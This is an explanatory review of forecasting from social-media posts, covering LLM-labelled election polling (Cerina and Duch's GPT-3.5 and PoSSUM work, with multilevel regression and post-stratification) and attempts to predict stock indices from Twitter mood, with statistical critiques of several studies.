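In *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, Cerina and Duch (2025) use a language model to fill in a survey on behalf of each user. They tested the method on the 2020 presidential election, using about three million tweets by 492,539 users that contained "Trump" or "Biden". They searched around the centre of each congressional district to cover the whole country. *Royal Society Open Science* published the final version of the paper in March 2026.

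Cerina and Duch drew a random sample of these users from those who had tweeted at least ten times. They gave GPT-3.5 each user's profile and last ten tweets, and asked it to choose the most likely sex, age group, ethnicity, income bracket, education, 2016 vote and 2020 vote. The options for 2020 included staying at home. They put the questions in a random order for each user because a language model's earlier answers affect its later ones. For example, labelling someone a graduate might make the model more likely to label them a Democrat. This produced 4,459 completed surveys for less than one cent each. A second sample had 30,154 users but only five tweets each.

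The researchers had no record of how the users voted, so they compared GPT-3.5's answers with those of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who had labelled almost the same set of users during the campaign. GPT-3.5 and the workers gave the same 2020 vote for 81 per cent of the 3,537 users compared. When both chose one of the two main parties, they agreed 97 per cent of the time. They seldom agreed about who would not vote. The workers put 354 users in that group and GPT-3.5 put 366, but only 71 users were in both.

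The demographic labels were less reliable than the party labels. Cerina and Duch estimate that replacing a human rater with GPT-3.5 would move an extra 590 of every 1,000 users into the top income bracket (above $100,000) and 183 from non-graduate to graduate. The next step uses these labels to decide how much weight each kind of user should have.

### Multilevel regression and post-stratification

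Post-stratification reweights groups of people so that each counts in proportion to its true size in the population. Suppose a researcher has 100 users from one state, 80 of them graduates, while only 40 per cent of the state's voters are graduates:

| Group | Share of sample | Share of voters | Support for party A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Non-graduates | 20% | 60% | 40% |

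In the raw sample, party A has 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56 per cent. Weighting the groups by their share of the voters gives 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 48 per cent, so party A goes from winning to losing a two-party race. In general, if group m has w members and a proportion π of them support the party, the estimate for a state is

θ = Σ wₘπₘ / Σ wₘ,

with the sums taken over all the groups in that state.

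Two groups are rarely enough, because age, ethnicity and income also affect both who uses X and how people vote. Cerina and Duch divided the American population into 117,844 groups, or cells, using census data extended with estimates of how people voted in 2016. One cell contains black women in Alabama aged 55 to 64, without a degree, with a household income of $50,000 to $75,000, who voted Republican in 2016. There are about 26 cells for every user in the ten-tweet sample, so most cells contain no users from the sample.

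Multilevel regression fills them in. Instead of estimating each cell separately, it adds up the effects of the characteristics that define it:

log(π / (1 − π)) = baseline + state + age + sex + ethnicity + income + education + 2016 vote + …

The remaining terms include the day of the campaign and facts about the state, such as its previous results. The model can produce an estimate for a black woman in Alabama even if the sample contains nobody quite like her, because other users provide evidence about each of her characteristics.

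"Multilevel" means that the regression pulls the effects of small groups towards those of similar groups. A simplified version of the calculation is

estimate = (n × group average + k × overall average) / (n + k),

where n is the number of people in the group and k is larger when groups tend to resemble one another. Suppose three of four sampled users in Wyoming support Joe Biden, but the regression would expect only 30 per cent from what it has learned elsewhere. With k = 36, the estimate is (4 × 75 + 36 × 30) / 40 = 34.5 per cent, far more plausible than 75. The cost is that a state with unusual opinions will look too ordinary unless the sample contains many people from it.

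### Correcting for who posts

Reweighting helps only if the users in each group vote like the rest of that group. Graduates who tweet about politics may be more Democratic than other graduates, and giving graduates the right total weight doesn't correct this difference. *Who's Tweeting About the President* (2020) found that the tone of tweets about Barack Obama was no substitute for his approval rating, even after adjusting for demographics. The two series had similar long-term trends but differed in detail.

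Cerina and Duch therefore borrowed a correction that the political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng had developed for samples in which one outcome is over-represented. If n₁ sampled users support a party and n₀ don't, and the corresponding numbers in the population are N₁ and N₀, the correction is

log[(n₁ / n₀) / (N₁ / N₀)].

Suppose 60 per cent of the users support a party whose true support is 52 per cent. The odds are 1.5 in the sample and 1.08 in the population, so the sample's odds are 1.38 times the population's. The regression divides the odds by 1.38 in every cell. A cell at 60 per cent falls to 52, and one at 40 falls to 32.5.

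In the simulated elections with this kind of selection, the correction reduced the extra bias, compared with random sampling, from an average of 9.3 percentage points to 1.5. The method assumes that people are over-represented because of how they vote. If some of the party's extra support in the sample comes from an excess of graduates, post-stratification already removes that part, and the correction can remove it a second time.

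The larger difficulty is that nobody knows N₁ and N₀ before the election. Cerina and Duch took them from the national forecasts of FiveThirtyEight, a website that combined opinion polls. Their method estimated how support varied between states, but it did not forecast the national vote independently of the polls.

### The 2020 test

The table gives the errors, in percentage points, in the Republican lead over the Democrats in each state. The bias column shows the average error in Biden's favour.

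| Method | People | Bias | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| X users, GPT-3.5, ten tweets | 4,459 | 5 | 6 |
| X users, GPT-3.5, five tweets | 30,154 | 9 | 10 |
| X users, human labels | 4,293 | 9 | 11 |
| Mechanical Turk workers' own votes | 2,492 | 0 | 9 |
| High-quality academic survey | 8,280 | 0 | 3 |
| FiveThirtyEight | – | 4 | 5 |
| Uniform swing | – | −1 | 3 |

All but the last two rows use the corrected regression and post-stratification. The ten-tweet sample did nearly as well as FiveThirtyEight, which is impressive for data that cost so little to label. The larger, five-tweet sample did worse, and its uncertainty ranges were much too narrow. A 90 per cent range should contain the result in about 90 per cent of states, but the five-tweet ranges did so in only 14 per cent, and the ten-tweet ranges in 65 per cent. Adding users narrows the range by reducing random error, but it doesn't remove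 the bias in the estimate.

The last row, a uniform swing, is the most important baseline. It adds the same national change to every state's previous result. This version used the true national change, which no forecaster had in advance, but a forecaster could have taken the change from polls, as Cerina and Duch did for their national level. If those polls were 4 points too favourable to Biden, the RMSE would have been at most about √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. Reading the tweets therefore brought no clear gain over combining the previous result with the national polls.

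All the main methods had a correlation of about 0.99 with the state results, mostly because the order of the states changes little between elections. A harder test is how much of the variation in swing between states a method accounts for. For the Democratic vote, the ten-tweet poll accounted for about 22 per cent of this variation, compared with 62 per cent for FiveThirtyEight. For the Republican vote, the figures were more than 40 per cent and about 61 per cent respectively.

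These tests took place after the election. *Converting the Twitter API into an Online Panel via Human Intelligence* (Cerina and Duch, 2020), dated election day, describes an earlier version that used labels from Mechanical Turk workers and no language model. Cerina and Duch moved every state 4 points towards Trump so that their average matched FiveThirtyEight's. The resulting map gave Biden 339 electoral votes and Trump 199, while the actual result was 306 to 232. The early version predicted the right winner, but it too relied on polls to set the national level of support.

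### Leakage from a language model's training data

GPT-3.5's training data ran until September 2021, ten months after the election. If a user in Georgia posts nothing that clearly shows a preference, GPT-3.5 might be more likely to choose Biden because its training data included many reports that he had won Georgia. The training data might also have included the user's other tweets, including some from after the vote. Separating training cases from test cases can't prevent this kind of leakage, because it enters through the labels.

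Cerina and Duch accept that GPT-3.5's knowledge of the result probably affected its labels, but doubt that this explains the accuracy of their estimates. They argue that, because GPT-3.5 labelled each user separately, it could make the whole sample match the result only by inferring that someone was building a representative sample and allowing for users it had not yet seen. They call this "far-fetched", though not impossible. As for other tweets by the same user, they point out that GPT-3.5's labels changed when the prompt contained five tweets instead of ten, so the tweets in the prompt must have affected the labels.

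Leakage needs less coordination than their first argument assumes, because a slight bias in each uncertain case would be enough to move a state's total. *PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025), a paper on the method's use in 2024, relies on this effect. Some of its prompts include the previous election's results in the user's state, because Cerina expects them to pull the labels towards those shares. Results in the training data could have a similar influence even if they weren't in the prompt.

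The comparisons in the table don't establish whether leakage explains GPT-3.5's accuracy. The Mechanical Turk workers, who labelled almost the same users before anyone knew the result, had an error of 11 points, compared with 6 for GPT-3.5. Cerina and Duch attribute the gap to careless labelling by workers with a long and tiring task, but leakage would also favour GPT-3.5. However, the five-tweet sample used the same language model and had an error of 10 points. If leakage explained most of GPT-3.5's accuracy, it should have helped at least as much when the tweets contained less information.

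### The 2024 polls

Polling before an election avoids the problem, because the training data can't contain the result. During the 2024 campaign, Cerina and Duch ran five polls with a new version of the method, called PoSSUM (Protocol for Surveying Social-media Users with Multimodal LLMs). It used a version of GPT-4o whose training data ended in October 2023, nine months before Kamala Harris replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate. *The 2024 US Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll* (Cerina and Duch, 2024) published results from the first two polls on 15 October, three weeks before the vote.

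PoSSUM changed the sampling as well as the language model. It split its quota of tweets equally between searches for the candidates' names and searches for topics trending on X, which were included to reach people who pay less attention to politics. GPT-4o screened out organisations, bots and people outside the United States. It then estimated each remaining user's sex, age, income, ethnicity and 2020 vote. The program dropped anyone whose group was already full, which saved money because X now charged for access to tweets.

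The program collected 20 recent tweets from each remaining user, or 40 if it had found the user through a trending topic. GPT-4o had to explain each answer before choosing it. Small changes in a prompt's wording can alter the model's answers, so Cerina used four kinds of prompt to infer the vote and took the majority answer. The multilevel regression then weighted the sample to match the population, including its 2020 vote. That past vote, rather than an average of current polls, was now the main political anchor.

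The final poll, from 17 to 26 October, included 1,054 users. It gave Trump a 0.65 probability of winning and predicted the winner correctly in 50 of 51 contests (the states and the District of Columbia), missing only Nevada. One election isn't enough to judge whether 0.65 was a good estimate, because a candidate with that probability of winning should still lose about one time in three.

PoSSUM picked the right winner in 50 of 51 contests, but repeating the 2020 winners would have been right in 45, because only six states changed sides. PoSSUM got five of those six right, missing Nevada. These successes were not independent, since all six states moved from Biden to Trump. Given the 2020 margins, any uniform swing to Trump of between about 3 and 7 points would have produced the right winner in all 51 contests. PoSSUM's own national estimate was a swing of 2.5 points, against a true swing of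 5.9. Adding 2.5 points to every state would also have scored 50, missing Michigan instead of Nevada. PoSSUM's achievement was to estimate a swing to Trump that was roughly large enough, without using the current polls to set it.

PoSSUM predicted state winners more accurately than margins. The RMSE of its margins was 7.3 points across all contests and about 3 points in the seven closest states. The error was much larger elsewhere mainly because the regression had pulled strongly Democratic and strongly Republican states towards the average, as in the Wyoming example. This didn't change the predicted winners, because an estimate of 20 points still picks the right winner in a state that Trump carries by 30. But only 61 per cent of the results fell within PoSSUM's 90 per cent ranges, and it did not put the seven closest states in the right order.

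Cerina also compared PoSSUM with 137 pollsters, using each one's latest poll in every state it had covered. PoSSUM's RMSE was similar to the average pollster's. It was 1.1 points lower than YouGov's, 0.5 lower than *New York Times*/Siena's, 1.4 higher than Emerson's and 2.2 higher than AtlasIntel's. These comparisons cover different sets of states, so they can't be used to rank the pollsters. They suggest that about a thousand X users, suitably weighted, could give state estimates about as accurate as ordinary polls in that election.

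PoSSUM found that Hispanic voters had shifted only 1.1 points towards Trump since 2020, while other polls averaged 18.9 points. Cerina suspects that GPT-4o labelled many right-leaning Hispanic users as white, partly because it associated minorities with the Democrats. Post-stratification can't correct this mislabelling, because it gives Hispanic users the right total weight, but the users labelled Hispanic would still be more Democratic than the group as a whole. Cerina links the error in the Hispanic estimate to PoSSUM's poorer results in Nevada and Arizona.

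PoSSUM also overestimated minor candidates, much as mention counts had overestimated Germany's Pirate Party. When Cerina pooled all five polls, they overestimated support for Robert F. Kennedy Jr. by 3.6 points on average and for Cornel West by 3 points. Searches that included their names may have brought in too many of their supporters. The training data also ended in October 2023, when independent candidates looked much stronger and Kennedy had not yet endorsed Trump, which may have contributed to the error. An old training cutoff prevents leakage, but the labels may then reflect an earlier stage of the campaign.

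The polls also don't show that the method can follow opinion from week to week. Five polls of about a thousand users were too few to tell, and Cerina calls the test inconclusive. In the 2020 data, the ten-tweet poll's daily estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with FiveThirtyEight's average for the Democrats but only 0.20 for the Republicans.

To repeat the exercise in another country, researchers would need enough tweets, detailed population data (preferably including past votes) and a way to place users in the right constituency. Cerina and Duch say that most countries lack suitable public data. GPT-4o's trouble with minor candidates had little effect on its U.S. forecast because the country has only two large parties. In a country with six or seven parties, the same weakness could affect most of the forecast.

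### Simulated voters

Cerina also raises the possibility that GPT-4o might have done as well from demographic descriptions alone, without the tweets. Many researchers and companies use language models this way. They describe an imaginary voter, such as a 45-year-old woman with a degree and a given income, and ask how she would vote. Such a simulation can draw on patterns in the training data, but unlike PoSSUM it has no new evidence from real people during the campaign.

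von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *United in Diversity?*, tested this on the 2024 European Parliament elections. They gave three language models background information on 26,000 eligible voters and asked how each would vote. Compared with the actual results, the predictions largely failed. Accuracy varied between countries and languages, and the models needed detailed information about each person's attitudes. A forecaster would have to run a survey to get that information, and could simply ask about the vote in the same survey.

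This does not prove that PoSSUM worked because of the tweets, since the two studies covered different elections and party systems. A direct test would be to run the same language model on the same PoSSUM users twice, once with their tweets and once with only their demographic labels and past vote.

Companies already sell simulated polls. The pollster G. Elliott Morris describes start-ups, including Aaru in New York, that use language models in place of human interviewees. After Aaru picked the wrong election winner, its co-founder Cameron Fink defended the forecast as "within the margin of error", according to Al-Sibai of the news site Futurism. But the usual margin of error measures the chance error from sampling real people at random. A company can shrink that margin almost to zero by simulating a million voters, without correcting any of the language model's mistakes about the electorate.

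Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) combine the two approaches in *ElectionSim* by basing simulated voters on real posts. They collected 30 tweets from each of about a million Twitter users, estimated the users' demographics and politics, and selected voters to match each state's population. Language models then answered survey questions as those voters. For the 2020 presidential election, the simulation got 47 of 51 contests right, one more than assuming each would go to the same party as in 2016.

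Even that one-state lead is doubtful, because some of the simulated voters may have been based on tweets about the result. The tweets ran until 29 December 2020, eight weeks after the vote, and the filters that Zhang and colleagues describe do not remove those posted after the vote.

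## Stock indices: does public mood move first?

Much of the work on forecasting stock indices from tweets is based on the mood hypothesis, the idea that people's moods affect how they trade and that changes in mood appear in their tweets before they appear in prices.

Before Twitter, economists looked for effects of public mood on share prices by studying things that can alter the mood of a whole country, such as the weather and football results. In theory, buying prompted by a good mood pushes prices above what the shares are worth, so the gain should later reverse, while price changes caused by real news about companies should last. Lachanski and Pav (2017), in *Shy of the Character Limit*, reviewed this research and found that shifts in collective mood affect the market immediately and the effect usually disappears within 24 hours.

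### Measuring Twitter's mood

For *Twitter mood predicts the stock market* (2010), Bollen, Mao and Zeng collected 9.85 million tweets that about 2.7 million users sent between 28 February and 19 December 2008. They kept only tweets in which people described their feelings with phrases such as "I feel", "I'm" and "makes me", and dropped any that contained a link. Hardly any of these tweets were about shares. Lachanski and Pav later read 3,000 tweets selected in the same way and found nothing relevant to a company's value.

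Bollen and colleagues measured mood with two tools. OpinionFinder is a list of 2,718 positive and 4,912 negative words, which they used to calculate the ratio of positive to negative tweets each day. They built the other tool, GPOMS, from a psychological questionnaire called the Profile of Mood States. GPOMS scores six dimensions of mood, which they named Calm, Alert, Sure, Vital, Kind and Happy. The questionnaire has only 72 terms, too few to match many tweets, so they used Google's counts of four- and five-word phrases on web pages to find 964 related terms. Each match adds to a mood's score, and terms that often occur alongside the original ones count for more.

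They checked the mood scores against two events with predictable effects. Calm fell sharply the day before the US presidential election of 4 November 2008 and recovered on election day. Happy jumped on Thanksgiving and returned to normal the next day. The scores evidently responded to events, but a forecaster needs them to change before the market does.

### The Granger test

To find out whether mood moved first, Bollen and colleagues used a Granger causality test, which compares two regressions. One predicts today's change in the Dow Jones, Dₜ, from its changes on the previous n days:

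Dₜ = α + β₁Dₜ₋₁ + … + βₙDₜ₋ₙ + εₜ.

The other adds the mood scores, X, for those n days:

Dₜ = α + β₁Dₜ₋₁ + … + βₙDₜ₋ₙ + γ₁Xₜ₋₁ + … + γₙXₜ₋ₙ + εₜ.

If past mood contains no extra information, the true values of the γ's are all zero, and adding the mood scores will improve the fit only by chance. The test statistic measures the improvement:

F = [(S₁ − S₂) / n] / [S₂ / (T − 2n − 1)],

where S₁ and S₂ are the sums of squared errors without and with the mood scores, and T is the number of days. A large F gives a small p-value.

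The name of the test is misleading, because one series can "Granger-cause" another without having any effect on it. If news of a bank's troubles reaches Twitter on Monday and most investors on Wednesday, anxious tweets will precede the fall in prices, but the news causes both. A significant F-statistic also doesn't show how strong the relationship is, or whether calm precedes rises or falls. The test evaluates the model on the same data used to fit it, so it doesn't show how well mood would forecast new prices.

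Bollen and colleagues ran the test on data up to 3 November, with lags of one to seven days. Calm had p-values between 0.013 and 0.036 for lags of two to five days. None of the other six series had a p-value below 0.05 at any lag.

Testing seven mood series at seven lags gives 49 p-values. If none of the moods had any connection with the Dow, about 2.5 of these would still fall below 0.05 on average, and four did. All four come from the Calm series, and each longer lag includes the days in the shorter ones, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. If the seven series were unrelated to the Dow and independent of each other, the chance of at least one p-value as low as 0.013 at a single lag would be 1 − 0.987⁷, or about 9 per cent. If all 49 tests were independent, the chance of at least one among them would be 47 per cent. The lags overlap, so the right figure lies somewhere in between.

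### Thirteen days out of fifteen

The result that made the paper famous came from a neural network. Bollen and colleagues used one because they expected the link between mood and prices to be non-linear. They trained it on data up to 28 November 2008 and tested it on the 15 trading days from 1 to 19 December. One version used only the Dow's values on the previous three days, and the others added mood scores for the same days. The table gives their accuracy figures as numbers of days, and its last column shows the average error as a percentage of the index.

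| Inputs | Days with the right direction | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Past prices only | 11 of 15 | 1.94% |
| Prices, OpinionFinder | 11 | 1.95% |
| Prices, Calm | 13 | 1.83% |
| Prices, Calm, Alert | 9 | 2.03% |
| Prices, Calm, Sure | 7 | 2.13% |
| Prices, Calm, Vital | 9 | 2.05% |
| Prices, Calm, Kind | 11 | 1.85% |
| Prices, Calm, Happy | 12 | 1.79% |

The abstract gives the best accuracy as 87.6 per cent, which no whole number of days out of 15 can produce. The correct figure is 13 out of 15, or 86.7 per cent. Someone tossing a fair coin for each day would be right on 13, 14 or 15 days with probability

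(105 + 15 + 1) / 2¹⁵ = 121 / 32,768 = 0.0037,

or about 0.4 per cent. This would be the right figure if the researchers had tested a single model. The next table shows how the chance of at least one such score grows with the number of models, assuming that each guesses independently.

| Models tested on December | Number | Chance that one or more gets 13 right |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and Calm only | 1 | 0.4% |
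| All eight in the table above | 8 | 2.9% |
| Each of the seven series at each of seven lags | 49 | 17% |
| The same, plus every pair of GPOMS moods | 154 | 43% |

Bollen and colleagues report eight models, so 2.9 per cent is the fairest estimate from what they published. They chose Calm and the three-day lag mainly from the Granger tests, which used no December data. The two larger figures would apply only if they had also tested the other combinations on the December data and not reported the results.

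A coin toss is a weak baseline, since the network got 11 of the 15 days right from past prices alone. Adding Calm raised the total to 13. If the network's true accuracy without mood data was 11 out of 15, it would get 13 or more days right by luck about 19 per cent of the time. The six models that included Calm averaged 10.2 correct days, fewer than the model without mood data.

The choice of test period is another weakness. Bollen and colleagues picked these three weeks because prices had become more stable and there were no unusual public events. They estimated a 3.4 per cent chance of finding such a good result somewhere in their ten months of data, but this calculation assumes a single model. Lachanski and Pav point out that a period without extreme price changes also lowers the average error, so errors are unlikely to be as low at other times.

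### Rebuilding the calm measure

Other researchers had failed to find the effect in later years, but traders who read the paper might have removed the pattern by exploiting it. Lachanski and Pav therefore looked for the effect in data from 2008. They bought tweets from Twitter that matched the original search phrases, and used 10.67 million sent between 19 July 2007 and 31 December 2008. This range included earlier tweets that the original paper had left out without giving a reason. They estimate that their data include 90 per cent of the original sample, because users had deleted the rest.

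Lachanski and Pav could not reproduce GPOMS itself, because its creators had not published the algorithm and gave no meaningful response to requests for help from 2012 onwards. It was also unclear why the original Granger tests used only 342,255 tweets, since Lachanski and Pav found 787,715 tweets with mood words in the same months.

They rebuilt Calm from the questionnaire's "composed" and "anxious" words, expanded into longer lists. Each tweet's score was

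(C − A) / (C + A),

where C and A are its numbers of composed and anxious words. An invented tweet such as "I'm calm and relaxed, just a bit nervous" would score (2 − 1) / (2 + 1) = 0.33. The daily measure was the average over all tweets. They also tried a ready-made sentiment program with the same word lists, but concentrated on the simple score because its graph looked more like the published one.

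The table compares the p-values of their Granger tests with the original ones.

| Lag (days) | Original Calm, Feb–Nov 2008 | Rebuilt, same period | Rebuilt, from July 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.272 | 0.078 | 0.196 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.084 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.054 | 0.204 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.075 | 0.294 |
| 5 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.126 |

In the original period, the rebuilt measure appeared to have some predictive power, though only the five-day lag passed the usual significance threshold. This was a generous test, because Lachanski and Pav tried three ways of handling weekends and reported the lowest p-value each time. With the earlier months included, nothing was significant. The coefficients in the five-day model also changed sign from one day to the next, which no theory of mood and trading would predict. More calm three or five days ago predicted a rise, while more calm two or four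 days ago predicted a fall.

They then tested forecasts on the 40 trading days from 4 November to 31 December 2008, which include the original three weeks. They used a linear and a flexible non-linear regression, each with and without mood. The RMSE is in Dow points.

| Training period and model | Days right, without mood | With mood | RMSE, without mood | With mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From July 2007, linear | 24 of 40 | 25 | 274 | 273 |
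| From July 2007, non-linear | 27 | 23 | 331 | 296 |
| From February 2008, linear | 24 | 24 | 273 | 264 |
| From February 2008, non-linear | 20 | 22 | 441 | 335 |

Across the four comparisons, the models made 95 correct predictions without mood and 94 with it. Adding mood reduced the RMSE in every row, most in the non-linear models. But those models still did worse than a forecast of no change every day, which would have had an RMSE of about 286. In the linear models, mood reduced the RMSE by at most 9 points, while the index typically moved by hundreds of points a day.

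Lachanski and Pav blame the original result on a search through many moods, words and time windows, and on journals' preference for striking findings. They cannot rule out that GPOMS captured something their word lists missed, but a real effect of public anxiety should not depend so heavily on one unpublished set of word weights.

### Did the market move first?

The original mood scores may also have contained information from the future. To put the seven mood series on a common scale, Bollen and colleagues subtracted from each day's score the average over a window from k days before to k days after it, then divided by the standard deviation in that window. Suppose a fall in the Dow on Thursday makes Thursday's tweets anxious. This lowers the average calm score in Wednesday's window and so raises Wednesday's adjusted calm score, which then appears to predict the fall.

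Lachanski and Pav worked out the size of this effect for a mood that merely reacts to the market. If Xₜ = βDₜ + εₜ, and σ² is the variance of ε, the correlation between the adjusted mood and the next day's change in the index is roughly

−β / √(β² + σ²) × 1 / (2k + 1).

When β and σ are equal and k is 4, this correlation is about −0.08, even though mood has no influence on prices. This is leakage, but it may not explain the published result. The neural network used unadjusted scores, according to the 2011 journal version of the paper, but it is unclear which scores went into the Granger tests. The false correlation is also negative, whereas the paper presented calm as a sign of rising prices.

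Lachanski and Pav also ran the Granger test in reverse, using past changes in the Dow to predict mood. When they dropped weekend tweets, the p-values for the original period were between 0.016 and 0.043 for lags of two to five days. When they instead used the lowest mood score from each weekend, none was below 0.5. By this test, the evidence that prices led mood in 2008 was about as strong, and as fragile, as the evidence that mood led prices. *Modeling public mood and emotion* (2009), an earlier study by members of the original team, had found that economic and political events immediately affect the mood of tweets. In the autumn of 2008, many of those events were also moving the stock market.

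### The Twitter hedge fund

In December 2010, two months after the paper appeared online, a family-owned London hedge fund called Derwent Capital Markets announced that it would trade on the mood of Twitter posts. It hired Bollen and Mao as consultants. The fund shut down less than a year after it began trading, and by May 2012 Derwent had decided to sell its mood indicators to day traders instead. That business also failed, and according to Lachanski and Pav, its assets sold for about £120,000 at auction, compared with a guide price of £5 million.

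Funds close for many reasons, so the failure alone doesn't prove that the forecasts were bad. But it is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 86.7 per cent, as the Sharpe ratio makes clear. This is the standard measure of return for the risk taken:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free return) / standard deviation of returns.

To make the daily ratio annual, analysts usually multiply it by √252, the square root of the number of trading days in a year. Over the long run, the American stock market has had an annual ratio of 0.3 to 0.5.

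A trader who bets the same amount each day on the direction of the index, and is right with probability p, gains on average (2p − 1) times the size of a typical move. That move is about 0.8 standard deviations if returns are normally distributed. For p = 0.867, the average gain is 0.59 standard deviations a day, which gives an annual Sharpe ratio of about 11. Pav's simulations gave a ratio above 8. Even a trader who was right on 55 per cent of days would have a ratio of about 1.3, far better than the market's long-run record.

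### Mood weighted by followers

A later attempt to replicate the mood effect used roughly 100 million tweets published in Germany between January 2011 and November 2013. The two researchers found no significant relationship between the overall mood of the tweets and the German stock market. They did find a relationship after giving more weight to tweets by people with many followers, reasoning that moods spread between users and that a popular user's mood reaches more people.

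They designed a trading strategy on the earlier part of the data and tested it on the later part. The portfolio grew by up to 36 per cent in six months after assumed trading costs of €5 per trade, and it still beat the market indices at €10 per trade.

This is better evidence than results from three weeks in December, since the researchers separated training from testing and deducted costs. The idea also makes sense, because a mood takes time to spread, which could give a forecaster a head start. But they turned to followers after the simpler measure had failed, and the "up to" 36 per cent figure is for the best version of the strategy. Six months is also a short test. Follower counts include fake accounts, and a user with a million followers may be a news outlet reporting events that investors already know about.

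### Tweets about finance

General mood can forecast prices only by affecting how people trade. Tweets about finance might also contain information, or reflect what investors expect. In *More than Words* (2023), Adams, Ajello and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board, the US central bank, built an index from 4.4 million such tweets posted from 2007 to April 2023. Each tweet contained at least one word from each of three groups: financial contracts, such as "bond"; institutions, such as "company"; and terms such as "default" or "yield". This rule excludes most tweets that use "bond" to mean friendship. They scored the tone of each tweet from −1 to 1 using FinBERT, a language model for financial text.

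Adams and colleagues' Twitter Financial Sentiment Index moves broadly with surveys of consumer confidence and with corporate bond spreads, the extra interest that companies pay to borrow compared with the government. To test it as a forecast, they compared the tone of tweets sent between 4 pm and 9 am with the return on the S&P 500 index of large American companies during the following trading day. Over 2,955 days, tone that was worse by one standard deviation was followed by a return about 0.06 percentage points lower, after allowing for news coverage, past returns and other common predictors.

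Overnight tone accounts for about 0.2 per cent of the variation in daily returns. On its own, it would correctly identify whether a day was better or worse than average roughly 51.5 per cent of the time. Yet its effect without the other predictors, 0.05 points per standard deviation, is large enough that a trader who bet on it every day would gain about 0.04 per cent a day, or 10 per cent a year, before costs. The more important questions are whether the effect is real and whether anyone could have traded on it.

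The information was short-lived, as the previous day's index had no significant relationship with returns. Adams and colleagues tested a trading rule that bought the S&P 500 at the opening price after a positive night, bet against it after a negative one, and closed the position at the end of the day. The rule did better than holding the S&P 500, but they tested it on the same years in which they had found the relationship, and they ignored transaction costs.

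The opening price may also be a problem. In the regression, a 1 per cent rise overnight went with a further rise of about 0.5 per cent during the day, which is implausibly strong for such a closely watched market. This may be because an index's official opening value can be out of date, since it includes the last available price of any share that has not yet traded that morning. If so, part of the apparent forecast would be news that investors had already acted on.

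Adams and colleagues present a second forecast as their most notable result. When the Federal Reserve was tougher on interest rates than investors expected, the surprise tended to be larger if tweets had been gloomy beforehand. The tone of tweets accounted for 10 to 32 per cent of the variation in the size of these surprises, depending on how the researchers measured them. They found no relationship when all meetings were considered together, or when the Fed was less tough than expected. A forecaster could therefore use the result only by knowing in advance that the Fed would be tougher than investors expected.

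### Sentiment follows the market

The most detailed evidence on timing comes from *Market Signals from Social Media* (Cookson, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a paper for a 2026 conference. They used posts about 1,500 companies on StockTwits, Twitter and Seeking Alpha from 2013 to 2021. They removed the part of each company's sentiment that its own news and past average could explain, then combined the rest into a daily sentiment index for the whole market, giving large companies more weight. They built a separate index of attention from the number of posts.

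In these data, the market moved before sentiment did. A return of 1 per cent on the S&P 500 raised sentiment by 0.14 standard deviations the next day and 0.07 the day after, while returns from before that made no difference. Sentiment showed no trend before days when the index lost 2 per cent or more, then dropped on the day itself and stayed low afterwards.

Higher sentiment helped to predict lower returns afterwards, the opposite of what the mood hypothesis suggests. When sentiment was one standard deviation higher, the S&P 500 rose by an extra 0.52 per cent that day, then lost 0.11 per cent the next day and 0.27 per cent over the 19 days after that. Theory predicts this reversal when enthusiasm has pushed prices too high. High attention was also followed by a return 0.07 per cent lower the next day, but it usually came after prices had been falling.

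Cookson and colleagues turned these patterns into a trading strategy. At the start of each month they estimated a regression on all the earlier data, then used it to forecast each day's return from the previous day's sentiment and attention. The share of the portfolio in the index on day t + 1 was

weight = forecast return / variance of recent forecasts,

with limits of −1 (betting everything on a fall) and 2 (borrowing to invest double). This is a proper out-of-sample test, and it covers 2,246 days instead of 15. The strategy earned 4.6 per cent a year more than the risk-free rate, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.2. Its yearly results ranged from a gain of almost 10 per cent in 2013 to a loss of about 1 per cent in 2020.

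Cookson and colleagues compare their strategy's Sharpe ratio of 1.2 with the market's historical 0.3 to 0.5, but American shares did exceptionally well from 2013 to 2021. The strategy's average market exposure of 0.096 accounted for 1.5 points of its annual return, so the market must have earned about 1.5 / 0.096 = 16 per cent a year above the risk-free rate. The same regression implies that the market's volatility was about 15 per cent, so simply holding the index had a Sharpe ratio of about 1.0. Over nine years, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly 1/√9 = 0.33, which is too large to tell 1.2 from 1.0.

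A fairer test is how much the strategy earned beyond its exposure to the market. That part of the return was about 3 per cent a year, with a ratio of 0.83, and was statistically significant. This is stronger evidence than any study of general mood has produced.

The returns are calculated by multiplying each day's weight by the index return, with nothing subtracted for trading costs, although the strategy adjusts its holdings daily and bets on a fall on 24 per cent of days. If it traded a fifth of the portfolio on an average day, it would turn over the portfolio about 50 times a year. A cost of 0.01 per cent of the amount traded would then reduce the annual return by 0.5 percentage points, and a cost of 0.05 per cent would reduce it by 2.5. Averaging the weights over five days, which reduces trading, lowered the return to 3.8 per cent and the Sharpe ratio to 1.08, so costs need not have wiped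 out the profit. The strategy also sets the next day's position using posts made up to the 4 pm close, so a real trader would have had to score those posts and trade at that same closing price.

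## Individual shares: what investors' posts add

Investors who post about individual companies may own the shares or know something about the business, whereas hardly any of the tweets behind the Dow Jones mood study were about shares. Investors often tag a post with a "cashtag", a dollar sign followed by the company's stock market symbol ($AAPL for Apple), so a researcher knows which price to compare it with. A stock index has one return a day, while a researcher who follows 1,500 companies has up to 1,500, and can check whether the companies that people praised one day did better the next than the ones they criticised.

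### Message boards in 2000

Antweiler and Frank (2004), in *Is All That Talk Just Noise?*, studied investors' posts about individual shares before Twitter existed. They collected more than 1.5 million messages posted during 2000 on Yahoo! Finance and Raging Bull, two websites with a separate message board for each company. The messages were about 45 large companies, 30 from the Dow Jones Industrial Average and 15 from an internet index.

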